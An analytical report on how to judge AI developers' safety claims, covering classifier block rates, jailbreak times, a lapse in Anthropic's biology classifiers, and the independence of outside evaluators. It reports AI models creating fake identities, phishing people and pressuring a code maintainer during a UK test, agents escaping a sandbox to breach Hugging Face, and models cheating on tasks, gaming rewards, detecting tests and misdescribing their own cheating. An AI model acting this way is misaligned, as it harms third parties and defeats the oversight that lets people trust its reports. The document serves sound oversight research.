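A developer can argue that a model isn't able to help anyone make a biological weapon, or that safeguards would stop people from using it to make one. Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers relied on the first argument. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they needed the second.

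Anthropic built its classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as mainly about attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise.

Anthropic now also relies on safeguards against stronger attackers. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, but between its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give these attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold.

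### What a block rate measures

A block rate depends heavily on which requests the developer puts in the test. Suppose a classifier stops every crude request and half of the carefully written ones. It would block 95% of a test with 900 crude requests and 100 careful ones, but only 75% of a test with 500 of each. A competent attacker would send only careful requests and get through half the time, whichever figure the developer published.

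In 2025, xAI reported that its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when someone used a jailbreak, but a critic pointed out that the model didn't refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have intended its safeguards to cover a narrower set of topics, in which case its figures could have been accurate without covering sarin.

A developer can also reach a high block rate by blocking nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch, before the company loosened it. Readers therefore need to know how many harmless requests a classifier blocks as well as how many harmful ones.

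Even a report with both figures can be hard to interpret. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic technique in which Claude checks each conversation for misuse right after answering. On Fable 5, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

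The 78% measures agreement between two of Anthropic's own systems. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations and the new technique finds none of the other 20%, the technique finds about 62% of all harmful conversations (0.78 × 0.80). The true figure could be higher, since the technique has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

The false-positive rate also matters because harmful conversations may be rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the technique would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. That is workable if staff use the flags only to decide what to read, which is the purpose of the priority score in each assessment. A classifier that blocked users on the same basis would stop about 10,000 harmless conversations along with the 78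 harmful ones.

Outsiders publish similar rates. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Cisco doesn't answer to the developers, but its figures also depend on which questions it asked and what it counted as success. It also sells security products, so it may benefit from alarming results.

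None of these rates measures how well a safeguard resists an attacker who adapts after each failed attempt. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, Kimi K2 resisted almost every fixed attack, but an adaptive attacker succeeded on nearly every task.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than a block rate because the testers can adapt, as a real attacker would. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

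The most recent figure is similar. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. This was probably the test of GPT-5.5 for which OpenAI supplied the malicious requests.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely by developer and topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team estimated that this took about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and about five hours for others'. Developers have concentrated on certain kinds of misuse, and the team can get answers to requests outside those areas in about ten minutes. A model can therefore look robust in its system card while users post harmful answers from it within hours of release.

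Six hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a well-funded group could easily pay for it. The six hours also covers only finding the jailbreak. If the person who finds it shares it with 99 others, the average is less than four minutes of work per person, and all of them can use it until the developer fixes the hole. The institute tells companies what it finds so that they can try to fix it, so a published time may describe safeguards that have since changed.

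Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work, because automated attacks require computing power more than expertise. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The results also depend on the testers' skill. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from Anthropic's August report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, but doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what attackers could find. In October, Anthropic announced that its own automated system had outperformed its bug bounty participants. If thezvi is right, that was an easier standard than outperforming the institute.

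Thezvi also objects to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that meaningful help with a weapon takes sustained interaction with a model. But an attacker stuck on one step may need only one good answer, which a jailbreak that works once could provide. In that case, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak would overstate the protection.

### What a bounty says about price

Bounties pay for successful attacks, so they look more like market prices. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). The programme is private, and researchers must apply to join. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming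 contest* (2026).

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional reports of ordinary security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times the biology prize, but OpenAI sets both amounts, so the ratio doesn't measure relative difficulty. OpenAI may expect a security flaw to do the company more damage, or it may have to compete with what other companies pay for similar reports.

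A successful claim on the $50,000 bounty shows that someone was able and willing to break the safeguard for that much. If nobody claims it, that is only limited evidence that the safeguard is strong. For a researcher who sees a 5% chance of success, the prize is worth $2,500 on average, which pays for 25 hours of work at $100 an hour. The prize could therefore go unclaimed just because a few selected people each gave up after about 25 hours, and someone determined to build a weapon might work much longer. Unlike an insurance premium, a bounty also isn't based on the expected cost of the harm.

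Anthropic has used a stronger argument of this kind for one route around its classifiers, in which an attacker might hijack an AI agent that is exempt from them and make it work on a weapon. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get meaningful help this way. This is partly because criminals already have a financial reason to hijack these agents and use them for free on ordinary work, yet no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded.

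This argument draws on the behaviour of many people who would profit from breaking the safeguards, which is closer to a market than one team's test is. But successful hijackers would have good reason to keep quiet, and an attacker who needed a few answers about a pathogen wouldn't need an operation large enough to be profitable.

Real-world misuse is the other kind of evidence that can mark a safeguard claim to market, and it shows that people do get past safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers abuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. In an earlier case, from late 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work in attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so a better detection method, such as the self-assessment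 it introduced in June, can raise the number of known cases even if misuse hasn't increased.

Hours, prizes and known cases also don't measure how much harm a break would cause. For novel biological weapons, thezvi reports that Anthropic put the chance that any one threat actor tries to make one at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500, a 400-fold range. In thezvi's view, some of the inputs were too low.

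### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes a failure that no attack on the public service would have exposed. The biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside vendors that supply people to converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the ASL-3 classifiers, until April 2026.

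About 50,000 people had this access, and The Next Web reports that they produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want to make known rather than novel weapons. It thought such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

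The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so the company had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Staff could find dangerous conversations only by going back to the transcripts.

After it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the retained transcripts for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 of them high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

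Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes a person would need repeated help over weeks to get meaningfully closer to a weapon.

The conclusion is plausible, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic had itself suggested that a malicious person might have got in as a red-teamer, and requests for dangerous information would have looked normal in that job. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 bad transcripts among the 378. A company of Anthropic's size could have read the other 348 without much effort. The check also relied on Sonnet 5 to pick out the dangerous transcripts, so staff could not read any that it missed.

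Anthropic did revise the rating in its February risk report, which had put the risk from known chemical and biological weapons at very low while the gap was still open. It raised the rating to low and now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

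The revision is still based on an internal estimate. Anthropic found the gap, designed the check and chose the new rating. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time it came out.

Outsiders helped expose a smaller failure on the same platforms. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that lets software use a model directly) and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers to block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, reviewed the logs, and judged the risk low.

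### A good control that isn't running

Auditors assess a control's design separately from its operation. If a company requires two managers to sign every payment over $10,000, an auditor assesses the design by asking whether a second signature would stop a dishonest manager. The auditor then assesses the operation by checking a sample of payments for both signatures. The sample has to come from all the company's payments. If the company also pays some bills from a second bank account that doesn't require signatures, a perfect result on the first account is not evidence about the second.

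Block rates and jailbreak times mainly measure how well a classifier is designed, since testers attack it where it is running. Anthropic's classifiers could have been excellent by either measure and still have protected nobody on the feedback platforms. In 2025 the critic of xAI's figures had warned that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were always on.

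A developer's description of its safeguards has the same limitation. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it allowed some users to work without the blocking classifiers and that it manually vetted their organisation, policy compliance and information security. This is a sensible design for planned exceptions, but Anthropic hadn't planned to exempt the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms, so the vetting didn't cover them. A reviewer who read only the description would have had no reason to ask about them.

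The hours and prizes measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but an attacker needs only the easiest route to a model. A safeguard that takes experts six hours to break is little help if someone can avoid it by taking a contractor's job. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had avoided them rather than broken them.

Anthropic could have noticed the fault much earlier by estimating how many flags to expect. Staff and contractors on these platforms were testing the models with dangerous requests, and Sonnet 5 later found more than a thousand high-risk transcripts there. The classifiers should have produced flags regularly, so months without a single one were a sign that the control was broken.

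## Model behaviour: alignment assessments, outside tests and real incidents

A classifier can stop a person from misusing a model, but it offers less protection if the model deceives its users, cheats on a task or does things nobody authorised. Developers use alignment assessments to estimate how likely such behaviour is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) calls a model aligned if it reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. In the summer of 2026, several models broke such limits on the live internet, and Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk.

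### What a developer can observe

An alignment assessment has to establish what a model will do when it gets the opportunity. The AI Security Institute describes this as a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

Developers often start with simulations. They give a model a fictional job with a harmful shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. Anthropic (2026) ran such simulations on models from six developers. Assessors may also replay an earlier model's real work to see what the new model would do at the same point, and read the new model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports, for example, that in a test of whether a model damages live computer systems, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6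 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

Getting from a figure like 0.8% to a conclusion about catastrophe takes a long argument, which Anthropic split into eight claims in its August 2026 Risk Report. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. For the misalignment claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment itself. It describes the likelihood of the steps with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", so a reader can't combine them into an overall probability. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, although Claude was its subject.

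A trial with novices could replace an assumption about biological weapons risk with an observation. Claims about alignment have the fewest observable inputs of any in a system card, because the developer wants to know how a model would behave with real power and nobody checking, but somebody is checking in any test.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In simulations Anthropic published in 2025, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. A developer can count such remarks in the chain of thought, but a model might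 recognise a test without writing that down.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, found in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be asking. The effect is too small to invalidate a developer's tests, but it could matter for behaviour that is rare and serious.

All this invites the objection that a system card might read the same if the model were misaligned. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass the developer's tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the reader's estimate only to about 9.5%. If it would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2.3%. The developer's results are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ because of an assumption about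 how well a misaligned model can hide its misalignment.

System cards do contain bad news, so the objection doesn't apply to every kind of misalignment. In earlier system cards, Anthropic had described the two failings it later blamed for the summer's incidents. The objection is strongest for a model that hides its faults from assessors.

### Training that teaches the test

Training can also improve a model's results without improving its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model may find ways to earn rewards without doing what the developer wanted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February in which the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive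 disclaimers and caveats, so an assessor who counted disclaimers would have scored it as more honest.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs. This may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, making its chain of thought less useful as evidence for assessors. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including some that didn't work and some that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

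To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents. That is plausible, but the experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, so it can't show how much harm came from the faults that quality control missed.

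### The UK institute's test of July 2026

AISI found the clearest outside evidence about Mythos 5's behaviour by chance, while measuring how well models could hack. Its staff wanted to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, so they gave models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

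The institute had left internet access on to give the models the tools a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice in tests of maximum ability, but the public doesn't get the models in this form.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

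In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It sent real people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. The Record reports that these included phishing emails.

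The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs (9 of 43), but that isn't a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained effort.

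The set-up made the behaviour more likely. In some runs a mistake in the prompt made the exercise appear solvable only by going outside its scope. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that necessary. Neither fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs the model acted this way even when it had the information it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

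These conditions make the incident weak evidence about how often a public user would see such behaviour. It has an advantage over most simulations as evidence about alignment, because the institute had not designed an alignment test for the model to recognise. The people on GitHub were also real, although Mythos 5 often wrote that they were not.

### Replaying the attack

How bad the incident looks depends partly on whether Mythos 5 had good reason to think its targets were fictional. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for AISI with a replay, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that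 the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, more than half of Mythos 5's answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs.

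Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was fictional. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 carry on. They describe this as motivated reasoning.

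Other models had a milder form of the problem. Six of the seven in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in only three models.

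They also built 100 simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
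| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted the attack would fail, so it might score worse on easier targets. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because the model hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

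Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from more awareness of being tested.

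AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a pre-release test found more attack activity in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use, so the 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. Scores may instead be too low when a model suspects an alignment test.

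Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 has made such a claim about real people, and OpenAI has reported similar statements in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined, where the work was real. The recommendation seems right for a safety estimate, because a model that attacks targets it treats as fictional is dangerous if it readily treats real targets that way.

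### Anthropic raises its rating

Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had named two failings in August: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

After OpenAI disclosed an incident in July, Anthropic searched its records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic later counted four, all in cyber evaluations built by the same partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left internet access on. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

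In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but warned that the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

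This is the clearest case so far of outside events forcing a developer to re-mark a safety claim. AISI had published the most serious evidence ten days earlier. No rule required Anthropic to respond, but an unchanged rating would have been hard to defend in public. Anthropic also raised its rating for known biological weapons in the same report, but it did so in response to a gap in its classifiers that it had found itself.

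A bank does something similar when it reports a lower value than its formula gives because a recent sale has made it doubt the formula. This is better than trusting the formula, but it doesn't show readers how the bank reached the new value. If the arguments still supported "very low", either the incidents had exposed a weakness in them that Anthropic hadn't located, or Anthropic had added a margin in case it was wrong. Readers can't tell how large any such margin is or what would make Anthropic remove it.

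Anthropic's argument depends partly on catching misbehaviour before it does serious damage. But Anthropic later found, in its September study of its own incidents, that the monitor it uses to review transcripts would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in one of them, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. This is evidence against one of the arguments that supposedly still supported the lower rating.

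An outside review added little new evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The incidents also interrupted the testing that had exposed the behaviour. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it introduced new precautions. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most evaluation work, with tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring of runs. The precautions are necessary, but they make outsiders less likely to see a model attack a real third party again. Future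 evidence will come mostly from simulations, which models are getting better at recognising.

### The breach of Hugging Face

AISI's models could use the internet freely, but in the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI had put its agents in a sealed environment. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had underestimated the model, so its earlier assessments had given too little warning.

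Outsiders had evidence that milder misconduct was common in OpenAI's other models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported AISI's results for five models in July. AISI counted an action as cheating if a model used it as a shortcut to its goal and it fell outside the task's scope or broke the task's explicit rules. Over 475 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and GPT-5.5 11.4%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time and Mythos Preview 7.8%. Each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the ranking of OpenAI's three models is unreliable. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so assessors can't rely on a model to report its own cheating.

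Most of these shortcuts did not harm third parties. OpenAI had needed to estimate how far a more capable model would go when a task is very hard, and a cheating rate of 12% doesn't measure that.

Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the breach for METR and Redwood Research. They examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published their account on 26 August. Their investigation had stronger evidence than a review of a forecast would, because the break-in had already happened, although investigators could still disagree about why the agents did it.

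OpenAI has since issued notices about two more incidents, involving DSEwiki and the software library RubyGems, and published nine reports on misalignment. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. METR has found gaps in the monitoring that developers use to catch misbehaviour by their internal agents, so some incidents may have gone undetected.

### A shelved model and an outside cheating rate

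Developers sometimes reach an unfavourable conclusion from their own tests alone. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

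OpenAI marked down its own claim and gave up a release, much as it had paused work on Astra in August. But the decision followed a summer of public incidents, which may have made the company stricter. Outsiders also can't tell how close earlier models came to failing the same tests.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problems that led it to shelve the previous model, but showing an improvement would require Gray Swan's figure for that model.

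Comparisons with other figures can easily mislead. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview is also 0.8%, but it measures damage to live systems. A model can cause such damage without cheating, and even constant cheating may not cause any. AISI's definition of cheating is closer to the ordinary one, but its July rates come from hacking exercises and older models. A developer's own rate could confirm or contradict Gray Swan's only if the developer tested the same model on similar tasks and counted the same actions as cheating.

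The choice of scenarios matters even within one tracker. If Gray Swan ran each of its 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. A model that cheated occasionally in all 25 could get the same score, so a company that wanted to use either model would need to know which scenarios it had failed. This matters less for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because a rate of 62.8% would, on the same assumption, mean it had cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

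## How independent the outside evaluators are

Much of what outsiders know about the leading developers comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested unreleased models and investigated the breach of Hugging Face. METR depends on the developers for access, and until recently some could stop it from publishing its findings. The terms improved during 2026, but Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential evidence and used it extensively in November.

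### When a developer can veto a review

METR's earlier agreements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such terms still applied on 20 October, when Jurkovic and colleagues released METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but kept all their conclusions.

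A developer that can veto the publication of outside reviews can publish only the mistakes that suit it. The veto makes little difference to the value of a favourable report if the evaluator is honest and competent, but evaluators make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. A developer that commissions three reviews of such a model has about a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.8³), if the reviewers err independently. It could then publish that one and veto the others.

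There is no sign that Anthropic has used a veto to block a METR review, and some evidence suggests it has not. Anthropic did not stop METR (2026) from publishing its critical review in May. METR released the original version alongside the updated one and recommended the original, so readers could see what had changed. But readers can't know how many reviews have been blocked by a veto, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

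### The pilot with four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot reduced this power. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

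METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. They did have other ways to influence it:

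- Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, up to the point where it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

Letting companies withdraw silently can bias a series of assessments. If ten companies join and three get bad results, two of those three might withdraw before publication. Readers would then see one bad result in eight instead of three in ten. An American listed company that changes its auditor, by contrast, has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreement over accounting matters, so investors can treat a sudden departure as a warning.

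METR was unusually open about its own restraint. It wrote that it relied on good relationships with the companies, which had made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons is harder to excuse because a customer or regulator might want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

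METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step forward, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Six evaluators with passes to the building

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and Anthropic has given them company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

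Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of its training methods, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

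The arrangements METR disclosed in 2026 differ in how much its staff could see and how much control the developer had over the text.

| Work | What METR could see | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Strongest internal models, raw chains of thought and internal information | Redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| Review of misalignment claims, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
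| Assessment of research speed, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Decline requests and redact confidential information |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Redact confidential information, with no veto |

Evaluators with deeper access are not necessarily free to publish more. METR saw far more internal data for its assessment of research speed than for its review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, but in the assessment it could show readers only a small part of the most useful evidence. The access a team needs also depends on the question. Finding out whether a model hides its abilities requires running it, but training records may be more useful for estimating how fast research is going.

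Outside evaluators sometimes use close access to attack a system instead of reading about it. METR's *Updates* lists a March 2026 exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. Few outsiders could have carried out these adversarial tests without a developer's help.

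Developers have a reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to, since an evaluator that holds their secrets also becomes a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### What Anthropic removed in November

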